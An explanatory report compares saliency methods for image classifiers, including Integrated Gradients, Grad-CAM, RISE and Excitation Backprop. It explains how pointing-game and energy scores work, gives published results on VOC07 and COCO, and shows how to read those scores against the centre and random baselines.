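# Comparing saliency methods by localisation accuracy and speed, and what such scores can show about an explanation

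## What saliency maps are and what a comparison of them has to decide

A saliency map is a heat map that gives each part of a model's input a number for its importance to one output. Most work on these maps concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a photograph and return a score for every class they can recognise. The map is shown as a tint over the photograph, strongest where the numbers are highest. A saliency method, which many papers prefer to call an "attribution method", is a procedure for computing these maps. Under the categories in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), saliency maps would count as post-hoc explanations, because they leave the trained model as it is, and as local ones, because each concerns a single decision. Dozens of saliency methods exist, and people often rank them by whether the map falls on the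 object in the picture and how long it takes to compute. It isn't obvious what such a ranking establishes.

A classifier's top answer for a photograph of a dog lying next to a cup is "dog". A user runs a saliency method on that answer and gets a map that is bright over the dog's head and dark over the cup. Taken at face value, the map is a claim about the model: the pixels of the head did most to produce the "dog" score, and the pixels of the cup did almost nothing. The map doesn't show whether "dog" is the right answer, and it applies only to this photograph and this output. A map for the "cup" score should look different.

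Another method, applied to the same model and photograph, may well highlight the floor instead, even if neither program has a bug. Part of the reason is that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, while the model returns one "dog" score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that, without further conditions, infinitely many sets of importance numbers fit that one score.

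A model with two inputs shows how the conditions matter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Here $x_1$ could be a signal for a dog's ear and $x_2$ a signal for its muzzle, with a score that needs both. If the baseline is an input where both signals are zero, Integrated Gradients (a method described below) gives each signal half the credit. If the ear is already present in the baseline, the muzzle gets all of it. Deleting either signal alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, which suggests full credit for each and a total of 2 for a score of 1. None of these results is a mistake, because each measures something different about the same model. Explanations of real models also differ widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation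 between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need, which determines who can run them. Below, $f(x)$ is the "dog" score for an image $x$, and $x_i$ is one pixel value. A forward pass computes the model's output. A backward pass computes gradients back through the model, where a gradient is the rate at which the score changes with a small change in some earlier quantity. We measure a method's computation by the number of forward and backward passes it uses. Some methods also read activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. A black-box method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works even on a model that runs on someone else's server.

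### Methods that need gradients

The simplest map is the gradient itself, which Simonyan and colleagues used for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013):

$$M_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass. For a colour image, the gradient has three values per pixel, and the method keeps the largest. This value measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. For example, once the "dog" score has levelled off, small changes to the muzzle may barely affect it, so the gradient there may be close to zero even if the muzzle contributed to the score.

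Plain gradient maps also tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient jumps about over distances too short to mean anything. They moved in small steps from one image to a second that looks identical to the eye, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. Their remedy averages the map over $n$ copies of the image, each with its own random noise:

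$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the maps they liked best, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples, so a typical map takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The choice between averaging signed gradients and averaging their absolute values also matters. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

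Integrated Gradients deals with scores that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a one-input network, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x=1$. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, and the only input there is gets no credit. Their method picks a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

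$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. The credits always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

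The choice of baseline affects the attributions. If the baseline is black, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero at every black pixel, so a black muzzle receives zero attribution however much the model relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Later work produced counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each identify the method uniquely within a class of methods.

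Extremal perturbations start from how little of the picture the model needs. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for a mask $m$ that keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest, an operation they write as $m\otimes x$. For a fixed share $a$ of the image they search for the mask that leaves the highest score. Then they look for the smallest share that keeps the score at or above a threshold $f_0$:

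$$m_a=\underset{\|m\|_1=a|\Omega|,\;m\in\mathcal M}{\arg\max}\;f(m\otimes x),\qquad a^*=\min\{a: f(m_a\otimes x)\ge f_0\}$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal M$ is a set of smooth masks. Without the smoothness constraint, the search tends to produce unnatural patterns that fool the network. Fong and colleagues class their method as a perturbation method because it alters the image. If methods are grouped by the access they need to the network, however, it belongs with the gradient methods, because the search follows the gradient of the score with respect to the mask. They run 1,600 steps for each of six areas, or 9,600 forward and backward passes per photograph. The resulting mask is nearly binary, with few intermediate values.

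### Methods that read activations

A convolutional network, the classic design for image classifiers, works through a photograph in layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids of activations in which every grid responds to one kind of pattern: edges and colours in the early layers, parts of objects in the later ones. Grad-CAM uses the grids of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid $A^k$ by the average gradient of the score over its $Z$ cells, add up the weighted grids and drop whatever is negative:

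$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The method drops the negative part to keep only the evidence for the class in question. Without that step, the maps sometimes spread to other things in the picture. Computing a map takes only one forward pass and a partial backward pass, but the result is coarse. In the VGG network, a standard test model, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Such a map can show that a dog's head matters, but not whether its whiskers do.

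Excitation Backprop replaces the gradient with a probability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, imagine a random walk that starts at the "dog" output and steps down through the network, one neuron per layer. From neuron $i$ the chance of stepping to neuron $j$ is

$$P(a_j\mid a_i)=Z_i\,\max(0,\,w_{ji})\,\hat a_j$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection, and $Z_i$ makes the chances sum to 1. The saliency of a neuron is the probability that the walk passes through it, $P(a_j)=\sum_i P(a_j\mid a_i)\,P(a_i)$. Nobody has to simulate the walk: one forward pass and one backward sweep, which can stop at an intermediate layer, give all the probabilities exactly. The method assumes that activations are never negative and that a larger activation means a more confident detection. Connections with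 negative weights drop out, so evidence against "dog" has no part in the map.

The basic form has a weakness, which is that strongly active neurons attract the walk from almost any starting point. In one of Zhang and colleagues' pictures the map for "elephant" also covers a zebra. Their contrastive form adds an imaginary "not dog" output, whose incoming weights are those of "dog" with the signs reversed, and subtracts its map:

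$$C-\bar C=P_0\,(P_1-\bar P_1)\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}$$

$P_0$ is the signal at the top, $P_1$ and $\bar P_1$ hold the step probabilities out of "dog" and "not dog", and the remaining matrices belong to the lower layers. Subtracting the maps cancels whatever they share, and the method sets any negative values to zero. The lower-layer matrices appear only once, so computing the difference still takes a single backward pass. In the photograph with the cup, the cup should ideally fade from the "dog" map.

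### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

Occlusion needs the least explaining. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one portion of the image after another and recorded what happened to the classifier's output. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with a plain patch over region $p$, the saliency of that region is the drop in score:

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus p})$$

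The method needs one forward pass for each position of the patch. It misses redundant evidence. If either ear alone is enough for "dog", covering one of them changes nothing, so both ears get a saliency of zero.

RISE covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by $N$ random masks, record the score for each masked image, and average the masks with those scores as weights:

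$$S_i\approx\frac{1}{p\,N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f\big(x\odot m^{(k)}\big)\,m^{(k)}_i$$

Each mask begins as a coarse grid whose cells are on with probability $p$. RISE enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it at random, because masks that switched single pixels on and off would need far more samples and could make the network's scores erratic. The method requires $N$ forward passes. Leaving the smoothing aside, $S_i$ is the model's average score over the masks that keep pixel $i$ visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains. A region the model ignores therefore gets the average score over all masks instead of zero. This gives a raw RISE map a raised baseline everywhere, which affects any measure that adds up saliency over an area.

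LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier. For photographs the units are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME switches random subsets of them off, records the score of each altered image $x_z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results:

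$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\sum_z\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The list $z$ records which patches are on, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises a complicated $g$. The coefficients of $g$ are the saliency values, and computing them takes one forward pass per sample. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not capture the right regions. For example, a patch that covers both a paw and the handle of the cup gets a single value for both. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the sampling and fitting introduce their own uncertainty.

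### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose that most of the dog photographs in the training set were taken in one kitchen, with the same cup in shot, and that the classifier has come to rely on the cup. It still correctly outputs "dog" for these photographs. A saliency map that highlights the cup is accurate, though most people will think it is broken. If the map highlights the dog instead, it will look right but mislead people about what the classifier relied on.

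A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect the model to use. Jacovi and Goldberg made this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where plausibility means how convincing an explanation is to humans. They observed that an explanation can have either property without the other, and thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

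An explanation can support a correct prediction without describing how the model made it. "It has fur, ears and a muzzle" is a sound argument for "dog", but under Camburu's definition, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, a sound argument for the task is distinct from an accurate description of the model's decision process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. A noisy map may also be faithful, since Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels in plain gradient maps could be central to the model's decision.

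### What "best" can mean

Someone who asks which saliency method is best may want to know which one highlights the object, which runs fast enough, or which shows what the model based its prediction on, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

Checking which map lands on the object requires a marked region, a box or outline that people have drawn around the dog. A localisation score is any measure of how well the map coincides with that region. The pointing game, for instance, counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside it. Some users need only localisation. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to start off a segmentation of the object without training a dedicated model, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decision, towards localisation. For someone who only wants to cut the dog out of the photograph, a map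 that highlights the dog has succeeded, even if the classifier's "dog" score came from the cup.

Whether a method is fast enough depends on the job as much as on the method. The pass counts above range from one forward and one backward pass to several thousand of each. An investigator with one disputed decision can wait for a slow method, but the same method would take too long for an engineer who wants a map for every frame of a video. A user without access to gradients can use only black-box methods, however many passes they take.

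A saliency map is faithful if it shows what the model relied on. A hand-marked region can't test this, because the person who drew it saw only the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the model relied on the road, comparison with the car's box penalises a map that correctly highlights the road. Testing faithfulness requires evidence from the model itself, which is hard to isolate. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated the side effects of altering an image from faults in the model or the saliency method, so they turned to axioms. Wang and colleagues doubt that axioms are enough, because a method may satisfy the accepted ones and still produce useless explanations.

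## Running the pointing game and reading its score

The pointing game is the simplest check of whether a saliency map lands on the object, and it uses only the map's highest point. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2016, in the same paper as Excitation Backprop, and papers from 2026 still report it. It requires a classifier, a saliency method and a set of photographs in which people have marked every object of certain classes.

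### The procedure

The tester runs one trial for each class that is in the photograph according to its labels, whatever the classifier's top answer is. The photograph of the dog lying next to the cup gets two trials, one for "dog" and one for "cup". If the classifier had called the dog a wolf, the saliency method would still have to produce a map for "dog". Zhang and colleagues took the classes from the labels to keep the classifier's mistakes out of the score, because they wanted to compare only how well the maps single out a place in the picture. As a result, some trials explain outputs the model would not have given as its answer.

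The saliency method then computes a map for that class, and the tester finds the map's maximum. Zhang and colleagues chose the maximum because it needs very little post-processing, so testers can compare quite different kinds of maps. Any change that keeps the values in the same order leaves the maximum in the same place, so it doesn't matter if one method's values run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 500, or if a raw RISE map has a raised baseline. A map can also score a hit without covering the whole object, for example when it is bright on one ear of a dog and dark on the rest. Scores that use the whole map differ in this respect.

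The tester widens the marked region by 15 pixels on every side before checking whether the map's maximum falls inside it. This margin was meant to allow for coarse maps. The coarsest in the original comparison came from class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and had only 7 cells along the shorter side. Zhang and colleagues resized each photograph to 224 pixels on that side, so each cell spans 32 pixels and the peak can sit up to 16 pixels from the evidence that produced it, which is roughly the width of the margin.

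The margin increases the chance of a random hit proportionally more for small objects. Suppose the photograph is 224 pixels square and the cup's box is 40 by 40. The margin makes the box 70 by 70, which triples its area and raises a random point's chance of hitting it from 3% to 10%. For a dog in a 150-by-150 box, the area grows by less than half, and the chance rises from 45% to 65%. Scores with and without the margin are therefore not comparable.

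A map scores a hit if its maximum lies in the widened region and a miss if it doesn't. When the photograph has two dogs in it, either one will do. If $M$ is the map for class $c$ and $R_c$ is the region people marked for that class, a trial counts as a hit when

$$\operatorname{dist}\Big(\underset{u}{\arg\max}\,M(u),\;R_c\Big)\le 15\ \text{pixels}$$

The last step is to compute an accuracy for each class and take the plain mean over the $C$ classes:

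$$\mathrm{Acc}_c=\frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c+\text{misses}_c},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\mathrm{Acc}_c$$

Suppose a method gets 8 hits in 10 trials for dogs and 3 in 5 for cups. Pooling the trials gives 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The class mean, the average of 80% and 60%, is 70%. The pooled score gives dogs more weight because they have more trials, while the class mean weights both classes equally. A second method with 9 hits for dogs and 2 for cups has the same pooled score, but its class mean is 65%. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) keeps both the 15-pixel tolerance and the class mean, and new scores must use both to be comparable with the published ones.

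### The difficult subset

Many photographs make the game too easy. If the dog fills most of the frame, almost any map will hit it. If the dog is the only object, a map that finds objects regardless of class will also hit it. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a second score on a difficult subset of trials, in which the marked regions for the class add up to less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

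The subset is defined class by class, so one photograph can be difficult for one of its classes and easy for another. With the box sizes above, the "cup" trial counts as difficult, since the cup is small and there is a dog to confuse it with. The "dog" trial doesn't, because the dog's box takes up 45% of the image.

The subset is useful largely because each image must contain a second class. A method that returns nearly the same map for every class can do well on photographs with one object, but it can't hit both a dog and a cup with the same peak unless their regions overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested a correction for this on deconvolution, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. From each map they subtracted the map for "not this class", as in their own contrastive method. This raised deconvolution's accuracy on the difficult part of one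 test set from 49.4% to 67.7%. CAM stayed at 61.9% after the same subtraction, because its map for "not dog" is its "dog" map with the signs reversed, so subtracting it leaves the peak in place.

### Results on VOC07 and COCO

The two standard datasets for the pointing game are VOC07 and COCO. VOC07 is the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, and its test set has 4,952 images with boxes around the objects. The COCO validation set, as Zhang and colleagues used it, has 40,137 images and 80 classes. They used hand-traced outlines of the objects instead of boxes. Many of the photographs contain several classes, so they needed about 116,000 maps to cover the set once, or nearly three per photograph.

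They tested three networks of the time: CNN-S (an improved version of AlexNet), VGG16 and GoogLeNet. All three had learned to classify images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they retrained only the output layer for the new classes. The comparison also included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy over all trials, then over the difficult ones.

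| Zhang and colleagues | CNN-S, VOC07 | CNN-S, COCO | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | GoogLeNet, VOC07 | GoogLeNet, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 |
| Gradient | 78.6 / 59.8 | 38.7 / 30.1 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 73.1 / 45.9 | 36.4 / 28.4 | 75.5 / 52.8 | 38.6 / 30.8 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 |
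| CAM | – | – | – | – | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 |
| LRP | 68.1 / 41.3 | 32.5 / 24.0 | – | – | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 |
| Excitation Backprop | 73.7 / 52.9 | 35.0 / 27.7 | 76.9 / 55.1 | 39.5 / 32.5 | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 78.7 / 61.7 | 43.0 / 37.0 | 80.0 / 66.8 | 49.6 / 44.2 | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

The contrastive form of Excitation Backprop scored highest in every column. On VOC07 with CNN-S, it beat the plain gradient by only 0.1 points over all trials, but with GoogLeNet it beat the next-best method by 4.3 points. On COCO with GoogLeNet, it was the best method for 69 of the 80 classes, and Zhang and colleagues single out small objects such as remote controls, ties and baseball bats.

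Three years later, Fong and colleagues repeated the game on VGG16 and on ResNet50, a newer and deeper network. They used TorchRay, a software library they released with its own implementations of the popular methods and benchmarks. They added Grad-CAM, RISE, their own extremal perturbations and guided backpropagation, a close relative of deconvolution. They used the same VOC07 test set as Zhang and colleagues. For COCO they report about 50,000 images rather than 40,137, but the centre scores are nearly identical, so the two sets can't differ much.

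| Fong and colleagues | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC07 | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 / 44.2 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 68.6 / 44.7 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
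| Excitation Backprop | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 49.6 / 43.9 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | **90.7** / 82.1 | **58.5** / **53.6** |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | **54.2** / **49.0** | 90.4 / **82.3** | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | **88.0** / **76.1** | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

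The bold figures mark the best score in each column, and all of them belong to three methods. Extremal perturbations lead on VOC07 with VGG16. On COCO with the same network, Grad-CAM leads by 2.7 points. With ResNet50, contrastive Excitation Backprop scores highest on both sets, except on the difficult part of VOC07, where Grad-CAM is 0.2 points ahead. Contrastive Excitation Backprop also changes the most between networks, rising from fourth place with VGG16 to first with ResNet50, a gain of almost 11 points on VOC07. Over the same change, the plain gradient loses 4 points and RISE barely moves. Which method points best therefore depends on the network and the set of photographs, and some of the leads are small enough that they could be due to sampling error.

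The order in the table isn't final either. Rebuffi and colleagues used TorchRay to test linear approximation, which multiplies each activation by its gradient and sums the results. They combined its maps from several layers and reached 91.2% on VOC07 with ResNet50 and 83.8% on the difficult part, above every score in the table. The layer a map comes from can matter more than the method. In the same experiments, Grad-CAM scored lower at most layers of ResNet50 than always pointing at the image centre.

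The two tables overlap on VGG16, where the scores for the gradient and both forms of Excitation Backprop agree to within a point or so. Deconvolution scores about 8 points lower in the re-run on both sets of photographs, probably because the name refers to a different procedure in each table. Zhang and colleagues used what they describe as an improved version of deconvolution, and their figures for it (75.5% and 38.6%) are very close to Fong and colleagues' figures for guided backpropagation (75.9% and 39.1%).

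The pointing game scores a map's highest point, so a method with nearly binary output needs extra processing before it can be tested. The mask from extremal perturbations, for example, has no single highest point. For the re-run, Fong and colleagues computed masks of four different areas, added them up and blurred the sum, so that the parts present even in the smallest mask form a peak. Their scores for this method therefore reflect both the method and this processing.

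### Measuring from the floor

The first row of both tables is the score for always pointing at the middle of the photograph, without using a model. This rule is right 69.6% of the time on VOC07 because people tend to put what they are photographing in the middle, the objects are often large, and the boxes around them include some background. It is right only 27.8% of the time on COCO because the objects are smaller, the scenes are more crowded, and the outlines cover less than boxes would.

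On the difficult subset of VOC07, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 42.4%, which is lower than on the full set but still high for regions that cover less than a quarter of the image. The 15-pixel margin explains part of this, and the rest suggests that even small objects tend to be near the middle.

Any score has to be read against this floor. Deconvolution's 67.5% on VOC07 may sound respectable, but the tester would have done better without the network. LRP has the same problem with CNN-S in the older table, at 68.1%. One way to put scores on a more useful scale is to ask what share of the distance between the floor $b$ and a perfect score the method has covered:

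$$s'=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

The formula follows from a simple model of how a method scores hits. Suppose the map finds the object in a share $q$ of trials, and in the rest its peak lands in the marked region only as often as the image centre does. The score is then $s=q+(1-q)\,b$, and solving for $q$ gives the formula. Real failures may not fit this model, since a map that misses the dog may consistently peak on the cup, so it is safer to treat the result as a position on a scale than as a count of successes.

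On VOC07 with VGG16, the gradient's 76.3% becomes (76.3 − 69.6) / (100 − 69.6), or about 22%, and Grad-CAM's 86.6% becomes about 56%. The raw scores are only ten points apart, but Grad-CAM's rescaled score is about two and a half times the gradient's. The next table rescales every score over all trials in the same way. The rescaled figures were calculated for this report from the published scores, and Fong and colleagues do not report them.

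| Share of the distance from floor to 100% | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC07 | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 22% | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| Deconvolution | −7% | 4% | −3% | 3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 21% | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| Excitation Backprop | 25% | 17% | 49% | 30% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 34% | 30% | 69% | 43% |
| RISE | 57% | 32% | 55% | 37% |
| Grad-CAM | 56% | 37% | 68% | 41% |
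| Extremal perturbations | 61% | 33% | 63% | 40% |

Rescaling never changes the order of scores within a column, because they all have the same floor, but it does show how far each score is above that floor. The gradient's 72.3% on VOC07 with ResNet50, for example, is barely better than pointing at the middle. Rescaling also makes comparisons between columns a little fairer. Grad-CAM's raw score with VGG16 falls from 86.6% on VOC07 to 54.2% on COCO. COCO's lower floor accounts for only part of this drop, because the rescaled score also falls, from 56% to 37%.

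The rescaled figures are based on averages across classes, since those are what the tables give. Rescaling each class before averaging would give a different result, but requires separate figures for each class. For example, if a method scores 95% on dogs, where the floor is 90%, and 44% on cups, where the floor is 30%, rescaling the averages gives 24%. Rescaling each class first gives 50% for dogs and 20% for cups, which average to 35%. Either calculation is valid, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

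### Letting a map reject a class

The standard game tests only classes that are in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues thought this was incomplete, because a method might also produce a confident map for a class that isn't there. In their variant, the classifier supplies its five highest-scoring classes and the saliency method makes a map for each. If a map's maximum falls below a threshold, the class counts as rejected, and the rejection is a hit if the class is absent. For the dog and the cup, the five classes might be "dog", "cup", "cat", "chair" and "bottle". To score five hits, the first two maps must peak on their objects and the other three must stay below the threshold everywhere.

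With a GoogLeNet trained on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this version and contrastive Excitation Backprop scored 60.30%. Selvaraju and colleagues report that contrastive Excitation Backprop highlights arbitrary regions for classes the network predicts but the photograph doesn't contain. This is a defect for anyone using the maps to understand a model's wrong predictions, and the standard game can't be used to detect it.

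Selvaraju and colleagues describe the original game as measuring precision and their version as adding recall. Their version adds credit for correctly rejecting absent classes, which statisticians would more often call specificity.

The variant has its own drawbacks. The classifier's accuracy affects the score again, because the classifier chooses the five classes and an object outside its top five is never tested. The variant also depends on a threshold, which works only if a map's maximum value is meaningful, so a method that scales every map to the same maximum can never reject anything.

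The score a method can get without looking at the photographs also changes. If the test photographs resemble COCO's validation set, fewer than three of the five classes are present on average, so at least 42% of the trials call for a rejection, and a rule that rejected everything would score at least 42%. The 70.58% is therefore not comparable with any number in the tables above.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 use the test

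The definition of the pointing game score has hardly changed. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors (models that draw boxes around objects), still defines it as hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over categories. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) also applies the test to detectors, and reports an energy score and the number of forward passes alongside it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists pointing accuracy next to computing time, with the familiar centre baseline of 27.8%. It treats the game as a test of plausibility. Whether a hit can also support a claim about faithfulness is a separate problem.

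Researchers now run the same pointing game on newer networks, other photographs and even video. Small protocol decisions that made little difference in 2016 can now decide the result.

One such decision is how to score ties. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests saliency methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and passes information between them instead of applying convolutions. The test set has 565 photographs with pixel-accurate outlines. KernelSHAP, a black-box method that works on superpixels as LIME does, came first with 96.1%, and the next best method in the main table had 87.8%. But a KernelSHAP map has one value for each of its 80 superpixels, so its highest point is a whole superpixel of tied pixels. The scoring rule counted a hit if any of those pixels touched the object, even if most of the superpixel lay outside it.

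*Playing the Network Backward* resolves this by drawing one of the tied pixels at random. If $T$ is the set of tied pixels and $R$ the marked region, the expected score of a trial is $|T\cap R|/|T|$, so the patch of mostly floor scores a tenth of a hit on average. Under this rule KernelSHAP dropped below one of the paper's own methods, which had scored 85.5%. The maps were the same, and only the treatment of ties had changed. Any comparison that includes superpixel methods should state its rule for ties, and drawing at random seems the fairer one.

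Another decision is the shape of the marked region. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on 8 networks, some convolutional and some transformers. It starts from the traced outlines of ImageNet-S, but for the pointing game it replaces each outline with the tightest box around it. A box is larger than the outline, and the objects are mostly large and central to begin with. For a point chosen at random, the chance of a hit on image $i$ is simply the share of the image that the box covers, so over $N$ images the floor is

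$$b_{\text{random}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|R_i|}{|\Omega_i|}$$

where $|\Omega_i|$ is the size of the image. On these photographs that comes to 0.59, and an actual run with random points gave 0.61. A method that scores 80% has thus covered about half of the distance from chance to a perfect score. On some networks, some of the methods didn't even reach chance. This was one reason why *Does Explainability Transfer?* relies on the energy score for its main verdict on localisation and reports the pointing game only beside it.

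Averaging over images also makes it easy to calculate the score expected from random pointing before testing anything, since the formula needs only the boxes. But this baseline ignores where objects tend to be. Where photographers centre their subjects, pointing at the middle will usually beat pointing at random, so the stricter comparison is with whichever of the two scores higher.

The centre rule isn't always the strongest baseline. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) use COIN, a set of instructional clips in which people have marked when each step of a task begins and ends. They check whether the frame with the highest saliency falls within the marked step. On 300 clips, the centre rule was right only 7.3% of the time, while random choice scored 50.3%, 44.3% and 52.0% in the runs for three sizes of network. The marked steps take up about half of the frames, so random choice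 should score close to 50%, and the differences between its scores are luck.

Most of the methods did badly against that 50% floor. Integrated Gradients scored between 46.0% and 48.7%, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, between 17.7% and 37.0%. The new method, READ, was the best at every size, with scores from 53.3% to 59.3%, which is between 7% and 19% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. A user who relied on READ's top frame would still miss the marked step in at least two clips out of five.

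## Scoring the whole map instead of its highest point

In the pointing game, a map that stays on the object and one that covers most of the picture can both score a hit. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) gives an example from a vision transformer. The transformer's map for "zebra" has 61.6% of its saliency on the zebra, while its map for "person" has only 14.7% on the person and spreads the rest over the scene. Both maps peak on the right object, so both are hits.

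The pointing game can also be too harsh. In the same paper, a map for "horse" and a map for "boat" count as misses because they peak just outside the object's outline, although 64.6% and 52.6% of their saliency lies on the object. Most people who saw the whole heat maps would probably prefer the horse map to the person map, but the pointing game ranks the person map higher.

### The energy score

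The percentages above are energy scores with a small margin added. The energy score is the share of a map's total saliency that lies inside the marked region. If $M(u)$ is the saliency of pixel $u$ and $R$ is the marked region, then

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}M(u)}{\sum_{u}M(u)}$$

The energy score is the probability that a pixel lies on the object when it is picked at random in proportion to its saliency, rather than for having the highest saliency. A map with the same saliency everywhere scores the fraction of the picture that the object covers, so the chance baseline is the average of that fraction over the test photographs.

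For the Weighting Game, Raatikainen and Rahtu widen each outline by about four pixels on every side, because the edge of an object may also help the model recognise it. They average over all pairs of photograph and class, so common classes count for more than they do in the standard pointing game.

They ran both tests on COCO with six saliency methods and four networks, and the two tests ranked the methods differently. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately) beat guided backpropagation in the pointing game by 29.8% to 25.9%, but lost on the energy score by 20.4% to 24.5%. Grad-CAM++ takes its map from a late, coarse layer, so the saliency tends to spread beyond the object even when the peak is inside it.

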